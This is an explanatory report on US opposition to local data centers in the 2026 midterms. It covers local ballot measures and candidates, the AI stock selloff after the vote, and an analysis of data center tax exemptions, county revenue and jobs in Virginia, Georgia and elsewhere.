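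The latest survey shows no sign of a large change in opposition since the vote. On November 23, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition to local data centers at 57% of voters.

### Why "near where you live" matters

People give milder answers to questions about AI in general. In the Annenberg survey, 39% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, 18% expected a positive one, and 35% expected equal amounts of good and harm. Respondents can weigh harms such as job losses against benefits such as medical research, the one area where they thought AI would do more good than harm.

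People living near a new data center would hear its noise and share their water and power supply with it, but they could use its AI just as easily if it were a thousand miles away. So a person can like AI and still oppose a data center nearby. Among the heaviest AI users in Annenberg's survey, only 29% expected AI to harm the country, but 60% opposed a local data center, almost the same share as among people who never used AI.

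The drawbacks of data centers are also easier to picture than the benefits. Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) found in a May survey of 1,000 adults that 58.8% would think about higher energy or water prices and 50.4% about environmental harm. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of online discussion about the projects, cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38% of Americans thought data centers raised home energy costs, while 6% saw a positive effect. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When they learned that data centers support GPS and Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine.

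But location doesn't explain all of the opposition. In late August, YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) found that 51% thought new data centers were bad for the country and only 20% thought they were good. People who only wanted the buildings somewhere else would have answered more favorably. Most opponents also weren't reacting to a data center next door. *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (Bove, 2026) reported that only 8% of them lived near one, though most Americans probably don't live near one, whatever their opinion.

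Researchers disagree about how much of the hostility is about AI. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, describes an experiment in which people evaluated a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. They judged data centers as part of the AI industry, but judged the other facilities on their own pros and cons. Seb Wride, who worked on the ITIF survey, also thought the hostility reflected "growing concern about AI in general". Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* came to the opposite conclusion.

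In the Annenberg results, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between the spring and summer while views of AI hardly changed, so a growing dislike of AI probably did not cause the increase. But people who already distrusted AI may have found data centers a convenient thing to oppose.

### Local votes

Data centers had already come up in the November 2025 elections in states such as Virginia and Georgia. Fortune (2025) reported that some observers expected them to become a populist issue in 2026, and that Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was worried about their effect on electricity rates.

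In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, which has a data center project that Trump supports, approved a measure that *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) called first-of-its-kind. It passed by 2,710 votes to 1,371, or 66% to 34%, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The measure requires the city to get voters' approval before creating certain large tax districts, but it doesn't ban anything. Cities use these districts to pay for a new development's roads and pipes out of the extra property tax the development brings in.

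In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, went further and banned data centers completely. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reported that the measure won 88.34% of the vote. Voters also voted out politicians who had approved projects. In Festus, Missouri, which is in a strongly Republican county, they removed every council member up for reelection, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). In September, 68% of voters in Independence, Missouri, chose to recall a councilman who had voted for a data center and its tax breaks. By August, more than 530 counties and towns had restricted or banned data centers.

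The 41 local contests on November 3 continued the pattern. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a summary for the election site Ballotpedia, counted 27 successful measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, and 13 failed measures that would have helped or endorsed them. The successful ones included:

- five complete bans, three of them in Ohio;
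- twelve partial bans, eight of them in Ohio;
- three six-month moratoriums, all in Maine;
- a rule in Grove City, Ohio, that large developments need voters' approval, including any that use more than 20 megawatts of electricity.

The only exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of data centers and some other developments. Ohio had 21 of the 41 contests.

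These results don't measure national opinion, because most towns held no such vote. Contests tend to occur where a project is already controversial and opponents are organized enough to collect signatures. Still, the opponents' record is impressive. They won nearly all the contests, from Maine to Kansas, even though seven of the measures they defeated were non-binding statements of support that would not have authorized any construction.

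### The candidates

Democrats flipped seven Senate seats, at least 39 House seats and five governorships, according to Reuters' *Democrats' Election Win Spooks AI Investors, Hammering Stocks* (2026), published three days after the vote. ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) showed a Senate count of 54 to 44 on November 4, with two races undecided. By the afternoon of November 5, Democrats had also gained a net 262 state legislative seats, with some races still uncalled.

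Opponents of data centers won their biggest victory in Texas, one of the fastest-growing data center markets. Gina Hinojosa, who had pledged to halt new construction, defeated Greg Abbott, the three-term Republican governor. A governor may not be able to impose such a halt alone, and a new state law would need Republican votes because Democrats won the Texas House but not the state Senate.

Hinojosa's victory is less clear evidence than it looks, because Abbott's pause on new projects was itself a departure from Trump's policy of building as fast as possible. Democrats also did well in Texas generally, with James Talarico winning the Senate race by 55% to 43%.

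The Democrats who won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia had also taken tough positions on data centers in their campaigns, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). A Democrat also won the governorship of Nevada, one of the states where Porter had linked Democratic wins to the issue. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centers on a piece of city land.

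The Republican Mike Rogers wanted a moratorium on data centers, and Raw Story reported that some Republicans in conservative states did too. In *An updated look at Trump's approval rating in every neighborhood*, the polling analyst Morris (2026) judged that both parties were running against data centers by August 23.

On October 21 Trump tried to make data centers more attractive by suggesting that companies pay communities or individual residents a "dividend", modeled on Alaska's annual payments from its oil wealth. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported an October poll of 2,500 registered voters, most of whom said they would refuse any amount of money to have a data center nearby. Among those who would accept, the median price was about $10,000. When a developer offered that sum to residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, they compared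 it to a bribe. But Heatmap asked about a single payment, and annual payments might be more tempting.

### The industry's money

AI companies' backers spent heavily on the election, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts but can't give the money to a candidate's campaign. Leading the Future, a network of political groups, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025. Its supporters include prominent Silicon Valley investors and Greg Brockman, who, with his wife, also gave the $25 million to MAGA Inc.

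Leading the Future's groups backed candidates from both parties (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, Newsweek). Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, expected the industry to keep backing both parties so that any regulation would stay weak.

Pro-AI super PACs had trouble turning their spending into victories, according to the Time article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). That doesn't prove the money backfired, since candidates backed by the industry could have lost for many other reasons in such a bad year for Republicans.

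### What Democrats planned to do

Reuters reported that Democrats in Congress mainly wanted to protect consumers from higher electricity costs caused by data centers and to require independent testing of AI systems. It did not link either demand to a particular bill.

Utilities usually recover the cost of new power lines and plants through the rates they charge, so households can end up paying for equipment a data center needs. A law could make the data center's owner pay instead. Under independent testing, someone other than the developer would check an AI system for dangerous abilities or faults. This testing would apply to the software rather than the building, so it might do nothing for a town worried about noise.

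The Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence goes much further than either demand. Some Democrats are cautious even about restricting data centers. Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in Newsweek's webinar that parts of the country wanted the development, and he opposed a national construction ban.

Polls left it unclear how far Democrats should go in restricting data centers. Heatmap's *Most Americans Want a National Data Center Moratorium* reported majority support for a nationwide pause. But in July, Rasmussen Reports' *Data Centers* found that most voters didn't want Congress to get involved, even though they didn't want a data center nearby.

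Democrats can't pass much alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any that pass. On November 5, he appeared before reporters at a desk with a red "VETO" hat on it. But Democrats will have more freedom to hold hearings, demand documents from companies and bargain over spending bills.

### Did voters reject Trump's AI policy?

*Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026), published in the left-wing news site The Intercept, presented hatred of data centers as the main lesson of the election. That is a fair description of what voters think, but there is much less evidence that it explains why Republicans lost Congress.

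In the largest survey, which the Associated Press conducted with about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026). Most were worried about gas and grocery prices. NBC's exit polls also found that economic issues mattered most to voters, who preferred Democrats on these and almost all other issues (Knox, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge*, 2026).

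Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, asked voters after the election what had driven their choice, and AI came last, at 1%. Yet CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported from its exit polls that data centers were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both results can be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. Someone who blames data centers for a high electricity bill may also well answer "the economy".

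CBS also found that most people who opposed local data centers voted for Democrats. But Democrats were more likely to oppose them, so this doesn't show the issue changed anyone's vote. Most Republicans were opposed too, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Reuters gave more weight to dissatisfaction with Trump, mainly over the Iran war and the resulting rise in fuel costs. By mid-September, gas prices had risen 44% since the war began in February, and only a quarter of Americans supported the war, according to Roytburg. Bolt (2026), in *Here's What a Review of 50 Midterm Polls Reveals* on the conservative site Townhall, blamed the economy instead of the war. The two are hard to separate because the war raised gas prices, though ABC News' *Voter frustration about the economy went beyond gas prices, Voter Poll shows* (2026) found broader discontent, with three-quarters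 of voters rating the economy "not good" or "poor".

Voters gave a much clearer verdict on data centers in the local contests. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in places that passed restrictions. A Republican could vote against a data center on a local measure without voting for a Democrat.

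## Why did AI stocks fall two days after the vote?

The election probably triggered the steep fall in AI stocks on Thursday, November 5, because it made a slowdown in data center construction more likely. But AI stocks had already been sliding for a month, as investors worried about high share prices and expensive borrowing. Trump blamed Democrats and their voters for Thursday's losses. AI stocks recovered a little on Friday, after he declared himself in favor of Super Intelligence, but there is no sign that his post was the reason.

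### Wednesday to Friday

Market reports usually cite three indexes. The S&P 500 tracks about 500 of the largest US companies, the Dow Jones Industrial Average tracks 30, and the Nasdaq Composite tracks nearly every company on the Nasdaq exchange, including many technology companies. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, is in all three.

| | Wednesday, November 4 | Thursday, November 5 | Friday, November 6 |
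|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | +0.3% |
| Dow Jones | about +3% | −3.4% | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +1.4% | −5.5% | +1.1% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | +2.8% |

On Wednesday, with the Republican defeat already clear, the S&P 500 had its best day in three months. According to the Associated Press's *AI stocks keep falling, as oil prices and bond yields steady* (2026), US stocks usually rise after midterms whoever wins, and investors tend to like divided government because it makes drastic changes less likely. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reported that investors were also relieved to know who would control Congress.

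Thursday's selling began in Asia, hours before New York opened. South Korea's main index fell 5.3%, and the memory chipmaker SK Hynix lost 9.4%. In Tokyo, Advantest, which makes chip-testing equipment, fell 15%. Most markets with fewer AI companies rose, including those in Hong Kong, Australia and India.

New York stocks were only mixed at first, with the Dow up 265 points soon after the opening. Those gains quickly disappeared, and the S&P 500 had its worst day since Trump's "Liberation Day" tariffs in April 2025, according to the Associated Press' *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026).

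Reuters put the Nasdaq Composite's fall at 5.56%, its steepest in nineteen months. By its closing levels, the index fell slightly less, losing 1,421.52 points, or 5.52%, to go from 25,736.52 to 24,315.00. On Friday it regained 264 points, less than a fifth of the loss.

### What the $2 trillion measures

A company's market value is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. If a company has a billion shares and the price falls from $100 to $95, it loses $5 billion in market value, even if investors traded only a few shares. Nobody receives that money, and the company has as much cash as before, but its shareholders would get less if they sold.

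The $2 trillion appears to be the fall in the market value of the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 of the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. *Markets plunge* (Almazora, 2026), an article in the trade publication InvestmentNews, reported on Thursday afternoon that the index was down about 5.2% and on course to lose more than $2 trillion. "Tech stocks" describes the index loosely, since it also includes companies such as the retailer Costco. It leaves out AI companies whose shares trade elsewhere, such as Oracle in New York and Samsung in Seoul.

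The Daily Beast put the loss for the whole Nasdaq at about $2.5 trillion, in Palmer (2026), *Bitter Loser Trump Takes Petty Swipe at Voters After Crushing Defeat*. The two estimates are compatible, since a $2 trillion loss from a 5.2% fall implies that the Nasdaq-100 companies were worth about $38 trillion before it, and a $2.5 trillion loss from a 5.5% fall implies about $45 trillion for the whole Nasdaq.

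### From a governor's pledge to a chipmaker's price

Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, doesn't buy chips, and she had not yet taken office. Her promise to halt new data centers could still affect Nvidia's share price in several steps:

1. Texas refuses permits or takes longer to grant them.
2. Companies finish fewer data centers, or finish them later.
3. They buy fewer chips to put inside, or buy them later.
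4. Investors lower their estimates of the chipmaker's future profits.
5. The share price falls immediately, because investors pay for the profits they expect.

The restrictions can lower share prices even if investors expect them to fail. Suppose investors see a one-in-five chance that new laws will cut a chipmaker's future profits by a quarter. They should then pay about 5% less for its shares.

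A delay also makes future profits worth less today. If investors want a return of 10% a year, a profit of $100 a year from now is worth about $91 to them today. The same profit two years from now is worth about $83.

The weakest step is from the first to the second. A company that can't build in Texas may build in another state and buy the same number of chips, so one governor would matter much less than a trend across the country. Melissa Brown of SimCorp, an investment software company, told Reuters that the newly elected politicians were unlikely to stop construction altogether. But she thought any slowdown would cause concern because AI companies' growth had depended on building fast.

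### Which companies fell most

The companies that supply data centers lost much more on Thursday than the hyperscalers that pay for them. The figures for Meta, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet are from the afternoon, when the S&P 500 was down 4%. The other figures are from the close.

| Company | Main business | Change on November 5 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Computer and AI chips | −17.3% |
| CoreWeave | Renting out AI chips | −9.8% |
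| Nvidia | AI chips | −9.3% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | −7.5% |
| Meta | Social media and advertising | −3.8% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | −1.7% |
| Alphabet | Search, advertising and cloud computing | −1.0% |

This is roughly what one would expect if investors feared a slowdown in construction. If a hyperscaler has 100 data centers and plans 20 more, and states block ten of the new ones, it ends up with 110 instead of 120, or about 8% fewer. The company supplying chips for the 20 new buildings loses half of those sales. It can still sell replacements for old chips, but its growth depends on new buildings. The hyperscaler has other sources of income, and it saves the money it would have spent on the blocked buildings.

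If investors had mainly feared rules on AI models, Alphabet and Meta should have done worse, because both develop them. Some investors did worry about such rules. In NPR's report, David Busch of the investment firm Trajan Wealth mentioned both AI regulation and resistance to data centers.

However, suppliers also tend to fall further than hyperscalers when AI stocks drop for other reasons. On December 4, a month after the election, investors were worried about OpenAI's revenue. With an hour of trading left, Nvidia was down 8.1% and CoreWeave 12%, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). So the chipmakers' losses are consistent with a fear of Democrats, but also with a fear that AI will never earn back what companies are spending on it.

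Share prices in other industries are better evidence that investors were reacting to the vote, because they have little to do with whether AI stocks were too expensive. *From high-flying AI stocks to tariff-hit alcohol companies* (Troise, 2026) compared share prices before and after the election. Hospital companies rose by 6% to 10% on hopes of more public health funding, and big defense companies fell by 4% to 12% on hopes of an end to the Iran war. Trump's social media company lost 33% of its market value in three days.

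### Why they didn't crash on Wednesday

Investors knew the result on Wednesday, and the market rose. *Trump says voters should blame themselves for stock market rout* (Berkowitz, 2026) called Thursday's fall "an unusually delayed reaction".

Some investors were already selling AI stocks and buying others on Wednesday, the day after the vote, when Nvidia fell 3.2% while the S&P 500 rose 1.6%. Asian chipmakers' shares fell overnight. The largest losses still came on Thursday, and there are a few possible reasons.

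Hinojosa may have contributed to the selloff. She announced on Thursday that Texas would introduce new laws to protect communities from more mass construction of data centers, according to Reuters' *Wall Street stocks in relief rally after heavy AI-related selloff* (2026). The announcement gave investors who had dismissed her pledge as campaign talk a reason to reconsider. But it can't have started the selling, because Asian chip stocks had fallen before the American working day began.

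Investors also received bad news unrelated to data centers. Qualcomm's shares fell 11% after it reported disappointing sales of smartphone chips. That may have hurt other chipmakers' shares, but it hardly explains why power companies' shares fell. Two Federal Reserve officials hinted at further interest rate increases. If higher rates had been the main worry, the yield on ten-year government bonds would probably have risen, but it fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. The falling yield suggests that investors were moving money from shares into safer bonds.

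Forced selling is a more promising explanation for the size of the drop. Some investors buy shares with borrowed money. When prices fall, their lenders demand more cash, which is known as a margin call, and many investors raise it by selling shares. This pushes prices down further and can lead to more margin calls. Reuters reported that earlier worries about AI spending had already led to some margin calls. Because people who need cash sell whatever they can, forced selling could also have spread the losses to companies such as Boeing and JPMorgan, which each fell about 4%.

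### The decline before the vote

The Nasdaq Composite had reached its record on October 6. On October 22 it fell 2.6% in what ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called "the latest shudder for AI stocks". By the close on election day it was about 8% below the record. The Nasdaq-100 had fallen further, and the day before the vote it was already in a "correction", a fall of more than 10% from a peak.

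Critics had long argued that AI stocks were in a bubble. Nvidia's shares had risen by about 239%, 171% and 39% in the previous three years, and prices that high depend on profits growing quickly for many years. Borrowing had also become expensive for companies building data centers. The yield on ten-year government bonds, which influences what companies pay to borrow, had topped 5.30% in October.

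These worries help explain why AI stocks were so sensitive to bad news, and the election helps explain why they fell that week. The Nasdaq Composite closed 11.9% below its record on Thursday, but more than half of that decline had happened before that day.

### What one day's prices can show

Jay Hatfield, who runs the investment firm Infrastructure Capital Advisors, called Thursday "a true panic" and thought it was entirely about chip stocks and a possible AI slowdown. He may be right, but analysts who explain a fall the same afternoon are making an informed guess, because share prices don't show why people sold.

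In an event study, economists estimate how a share would normally have moved that day, given what the rest of the market did, and treat the difference from its actual move as the effect of the news. If Nvidia usually moves twice as much as the market, for example, a 4.4% fall in the market predicts an 8.8% fall in Nvidia, and only 0.5 percentage points of its 9.3% fall would be attributed to the news. The method works best over a short period with only one important piece of news. It works badly for November 5 because there was other news, and because Nvidia is so large that its own fall pulled the S&P 500 down.

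Share prices before the vote already reflected some chance of a Democratic victory, so Thursday's fall can at most measure how much the result surprised investors. It doesn't show that they were right to sell. By Friday, Gerry Sparrow, a portfolio manager quoted by Reuters, thought most of the feared disruption to construction would probably never happen.

### Trump blames the voters

Trump did not mention the falling market at his public appearance on Thursday. That evening he wrote, "The Stock Market crashed today because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday", and told voters they had only themselves to blame. He claimed the market had "suffered one of the Worst Days in History" and pointed out that Americans' 401(k) retirement accounts had dropped. He promised that the market would soon be "BIGGER AND STRONGER THAN EVER BEFORE".

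Many analysts agreed with Trump that the election had caused the fall, but his claim about history is an exaggeration. The losses were among the largest ever in points and dollars because prices had risen so high beforehand, but they were far smaller in percentage terms than the S&P 500's fall of about 20% on a single day in October 1987.

Trump was also inconsistent. Berkowitz noted that on Wednesday, when the election result was already known, Trump had taken credit for the conditions behind that day's gains. In response to the attack on voters, Palmer said Trump's handling of the economy and the war with Iran were major reasons Republicans lost. That reply concerns who was responsible for the election result and doesn't contradict Trump's claim that the result hurt stocks.

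Trump repeated the argument on November 25, writing that stocks were "down sharply because of the November Third Election results". Fiallo (2026), in *Trump, 80, Spews Delusional Reason Markets Are Tanking*, contrasted this with CNBC's explanation that stocks fell because of inflation, new tariffs and a retreat from AI and chip stocks. So much else had happened in the three weeks since the vote that Trump's explanation was much weaker than it had been on November 5.

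### Did the November 6 post help?

The timing makes it possible. On Thursday evening, stock futures, contracts that trade while the exchanges are closed, pointed to further losses. Trump declared himself "100% in favor" at 7:01 a.m. on Friday, and Nvidia was up 4% shortly before noon.

But share prices often recover somewhat after a steep fall, and investors got better news that day. Lam Research, which makes chipmaking equipment, announced that it would buy back up to $25 billion of its shares, and its stock rose 8.2%. IREN, a data center company, jumped 20% after reporting strong results. The Associated Press's *AI stocks halt their brutal, worldwide sell-off* (2026) gave both as reasons for the recovery and noted that Trump could still veto federal limits on AI, but did not mention his post.

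The post also gave investors little to act on. They already knew that Trump supported data centers and could veto bills, and he announced no measure that would get a data center built in Texas. A jump in futures within minutes of 7:01 a.m. would be much stronger evidence that the post affected stocks, but nobody appears to have reported one.

AI stocks were falling again by November 19 on worries that their boom might be over, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Around midday on November 25, the S&P 500 was down about 6% since the start of the month and roughly 3% below its November 5 close. It recovered most of that day's losses by the evening, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

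On December 4, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the quarter. *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* (Choe, 2026) reports that by the close, losses in AI stocks had erased the market's gains for the week. Investors were again asking, as they had before the election, whether AI would ever earn enough to pay for all the chips and data centers.

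## Do data centers make states rich?

Data centers have made a few counties richer, but there is little evidence that they make whole states rich. A county with many of them can collect enough property tax to save its homeowners thousands of dollars a year. State governments usually give up the sales tax on data center equipment, and may lose money overall if the companies would have built there anyway. Data centers employ few people once they are running. They may have lowered electricity rates slightly in the past, but they are now raising power costs in the country's largest electricity market.

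### Who gains and who pays

Trump promised riches to "States", but a data center brings different gains and losses to its host county, the state government and the households that share its power grid.

| | Main gains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Host county | Property tax on buildings and computers, construction work, some permanent jobs | Noise, demand for water, any local tax breaks |
| State government | Income and sales tax from workers and suppliers | Sales tax it doesn't collect on equipment |
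| Households on the grid | Another large customer to share the cost of existing power lines | New lines and power plants, higher wholesale prices |

These groups can be far apart. A family may pay more for electricity because of a data center two states away, while the data center's county gets all the property tax.

### Loudoun County's windfall

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has earned a lot from data centers. They provide 45% of its local taxes and 69% of the growth in its tax revenue, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The county taxes real estate at $0.805 per $100 of value but the computers in a data center at $4.15. At those rates, the annual tax is about $8 million on a $1 billion building and up to $41.5 million on $1 billion of new servers. The servers lose value as they age, but companies regularly replace them.

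Data centers save the average Loudoun homeowner about $3,800 a year, according to the county's development chief, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia*. He has an interest in promoting the industry, but the figure is plausible. He also said the county had cut its residential tax rate by 48 cents. If he meant 48 cents per $100 of value, the cut would save about $3,800 a year on a home worth $790,000.

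Other counties have gained too. Data centers paid neighboring Prince William County $293.7 million in taxes in 2024, 77% more than the year before, according to the county's *2024 Data Center Revenue Report* (2025). Cville Right Now reported that rural Louisa County cut its personal property tax rate by 15% and paid for $30 million of public projects in cash. In the Atlanta area, a typical three-building data center complex pays about $27.8 million a year in property tax after local tax breaks, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025).

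This is good money for a county because a data center needs few public services. It has few employees, so it adds few children to the schools and few cars to the roads.

Most counties can't expect to match Loudoun, though. It had an important early internet exchange and a dense fiber network, and it attracted data centers long before the AI boom. Counties also have to value the property correctly. Critics have accused Fulton County, Georgia, of assessing data centers too low and losing millions of dollars, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *DATA SURGE* (2026).

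### The sales tax that states give up

State governments mostly don't share in the property tax. They could charge sales tax on the equipment, but 38 states offer data centers tax incentives, often an exemption from that tax, according to States Newsroom's *Many states don't report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026).

Such an exemption keeps costing the state money after the building opens, because some AI equipment lasts as little as three years. *Big tech is investing millions in data centers* (Hong, 2026) cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data center could easily need more than $1 billion a year in machinery and equipment. At a 6% sales tax, exempting $1 billion of that spending would cost the state $60 million a year.

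Good Jobs First, an advocacy group that wants to end these tax breaks, collected the losses that states disclose. AutoInformed published its main findings:

- Virginia and its local governments gave up nearly $2 billion in fiscal year 2025.
- Ohio's losses rose from $555 million in 2024 to $1.6 billion in 2025, and Governor Mike DeWine paused the program for new applicants.
- Texas gave up $1 billion in fiscal 2025 and expects to give up $1.3 billion in 2026.
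- Georgia raised its estimate for fiscal 2026 by 664%, to $2.5 billion.
- Indiana had given up $655 million as of 2025, and Amazon received more than 83% of that year's benefit.

Fourteen states with exemptions don't publish complete figures. Among those that do, some initial estimates were badly wrong. Texas, for example, had expected to lose only $130 million in 2025.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that the exemption isn't a subsidy because states normally exempt business equipment from sales tax and are treating data centers like other businesses. Economists often favor such exemptions because a tax on machinery raises the price of what the machinery produces, which the state may then tax again. This is a reasonable defense of the exemption, but it doesn't support Trump's claim, because the state collects no sales tax on the exempt equipment.

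Texas is an extreme case. It has no personal income tax and no state property tax, so it relies heavily on the sales tax that it lets data centers avoid.

### Virginia's account

Virginia has the world's largest data center market and unusually detailed records. In December 2024, the legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reported that the state's tax exemption had saved data centers $928.6 million in fiscal 2023. Five companies received 82% of that benefit, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia policy group. JLARC estimated that each dollar of forgone revenue produced about 48 cents in new state revenue, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

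The cost has since grown quickly. Bloomberg Government reported that the state's share alone reached $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, about 16 times the early annual projections.

The table covers the investments companies made in fiscal 2025. The tax and job figures come from the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The state's economic development agency estimated how much tax the investments and jobs would yield over five years, roughly the life of the equipment.

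| Virginia, fiscal year 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Equipment and software free of sales tax | $33.2 billion |
| Sales tax forgone, state and local | $1.94 billion |
| State revenue gained over five years | $0.99 billion |
| Local revenue gained over five years | $2.08 billion |
| New permanent jobs | 1,610 |
| Sales tax forgone per new permanent job | About $1.2 million |
| Typical household's electricity bill | About $2 a month lower in 2023; probably less favorable now |

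The state and its local governments together gain about $1.1 billion more than they give up. Local governments get two-thirds of the revenue, while the state bears most of the cost.

These figures probably overstate the exemption's benefits. The companies supplied the investment and job numbers, which nobody checked independently, and the agency that built the model is responsible for attracting companies to Virginia. It also counted existing jobs as saved by the exemption, although only 1,610 of the 9,395 permanent jobs were new. On the other hand, buildings last much longer than five years and will continue to generate property tax.

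The estimate for household bills comes from E3, an energy consultancy. It modeled what customers of Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, would have paid in 2023 without the recent growth in data centers. In 98% of more than 2,000 scenarios, rates would have been higher without that growth. In the middle case, the growth saved the average customer $2 a month.

That result depends on how regulators divide the utility's costs among its customers. In 2026 Virginia's utility regulator, the State Corporation Commission, considered a proposal to move more of the costs onto the largest users. The proposal would cut a typical household's bill by about $5.52 a month in 2027, according to the commission's *Response to Senator Lucas Letter* (2026). This shows that the division of costs can matter more than the saving E3 found, though it doesn't mean that data centers had raised the bill by $5.52.

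Electricity bills are rising anyway. A typical Dominion customer paid $149.92 a month in July 2025, and regulators approved increases of $11.24 for 2026 and $2.36 for 2027, according to Cardinal News. Data centers are one of several possible reasons.

### What if they would have come anyway?

Virginia's sales tax exemption costs the state nothing if a company builds there only because of it, since the state would otherwise have had no equipment to tax. If the company would have come anyway, Virginia loses the sales tax and gains nothing in return.

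JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would not have come without the exemption. Georgia once used the same figure, but *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a University of Georgia study for the state's auditors, replaced it with an estimate of 30%. The study used records of 34 data centers that had used or applied for the exemption and data on projects in all 50 states, and its model allowed for competition from neighboring states.

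Virginia's result is very different with Georgia's percentage: a loss of about $0.44 billion. The exemption would account for 30% of the $3.07 billion in new revenue, or $0.92 billion, but Virginia would have lost $1.36 billion in sales tax on the other 70% of the equipment.

| Effect of Virginia's exemption | If it attracted 90% of the investment | If it attracted 30% |
|---|---|---|
| State government | +$0.73 billion | −$0.82 billion |
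| Local governments | +$1.84 billion | +$0.38 billion |
| Both together | +$2.57 billion | −$0.44 billion |
| Sales tax lost per new permanent job attracted | About $134,000 | About $2.8 million |

Local governments come out ahead either way. The state government gains only if the exemption attracted more than about 62% of the investment.

Virginia's own report assumes that 90% of the equipment would not have come to the state without the tax exemption. It still puts the benefit for fiscal 2025 at only $628 million, because it subtracts the entire $1.94 billion in exempted tax, including the tax on that equipment. Justice and Shepherd do something similar when they calculate that Georgia lost $433 million in fiscal 2025. Counting only the tax on equipment that would have come anyway reduces the loss to about $290 million, but Georgia has since raised its cost estimates so much that the loss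 is probably larger now.

Both percentages are uncertain, and Georgia's may not apply to Virginia, but 30% is probably closer to the truth for hyperscalers today. Virginia's exemption was worth about 4% of what companies invested there in fiscal 2025. Companies are short of electricity, and a discount that small is unlikely to make up for waiting years for a grid connection. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* also concludes that hyperscalers choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber. Smaller operators that rent out space may care more about tax breaks.

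Even the better result would not make Virginians rich. It comes to about $290 for each of the state's 8.8 million residents, spread over five years. If companies kept investing at the same pace, the gains from each year's investment would overlap and add up to at most about $290 per person a year.

### Jobs and wages

In August, Trump promised "jobs all over the place" in communities that accept data centers, as International Business Times reported. This is partly true during construction, when a large project can employ many workers for two or three years. Afterwards it needs only a small staff of technicians, guards and maintenance workers.

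Some reports give much larger numbers because they count jobs elsewhere in the economy. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains the method. Researchers start with a project's spending and estimate how many jobs it supports at the site and among suppliers. They then add the jobs supported by these workers' spending. Virginia's agency used such a model to add about 22,000 jobs to the 9,395 that data centers reported. These models usually don't subtract the jobs that the same workers would have had otherwise.

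Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing places that have data centers with otherwise similar places that don't. Similar places are hard to find because companies often build where the economy is already growing.

The Brookings researchers, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compared areas that got data centers with areas where companies had announced projects and then canceled them. Over a decade, employment in data processing rose by 56% and in telecommunications by 43%. But these industries are small in most counties, so a typical county gained only about 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which makes the modest result more convincing. The main weakness is that the study includes only 52 canceled projects, and whatever led companies to cancel them may have affected local employment too.

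Daniel Yue of Georgia Tech and Yiyang Zeng found larger effects. After a data center opened, employment rose by about 3.5% and wages by 5%, according to Hong. But the gains were concentrated in metropolitan counties, where employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5%. Less populous counties gained almost nothing, according to the Athens County Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*. A data center is therefore unlikely to revive a rural economy, though rural places can still collect the property tax.

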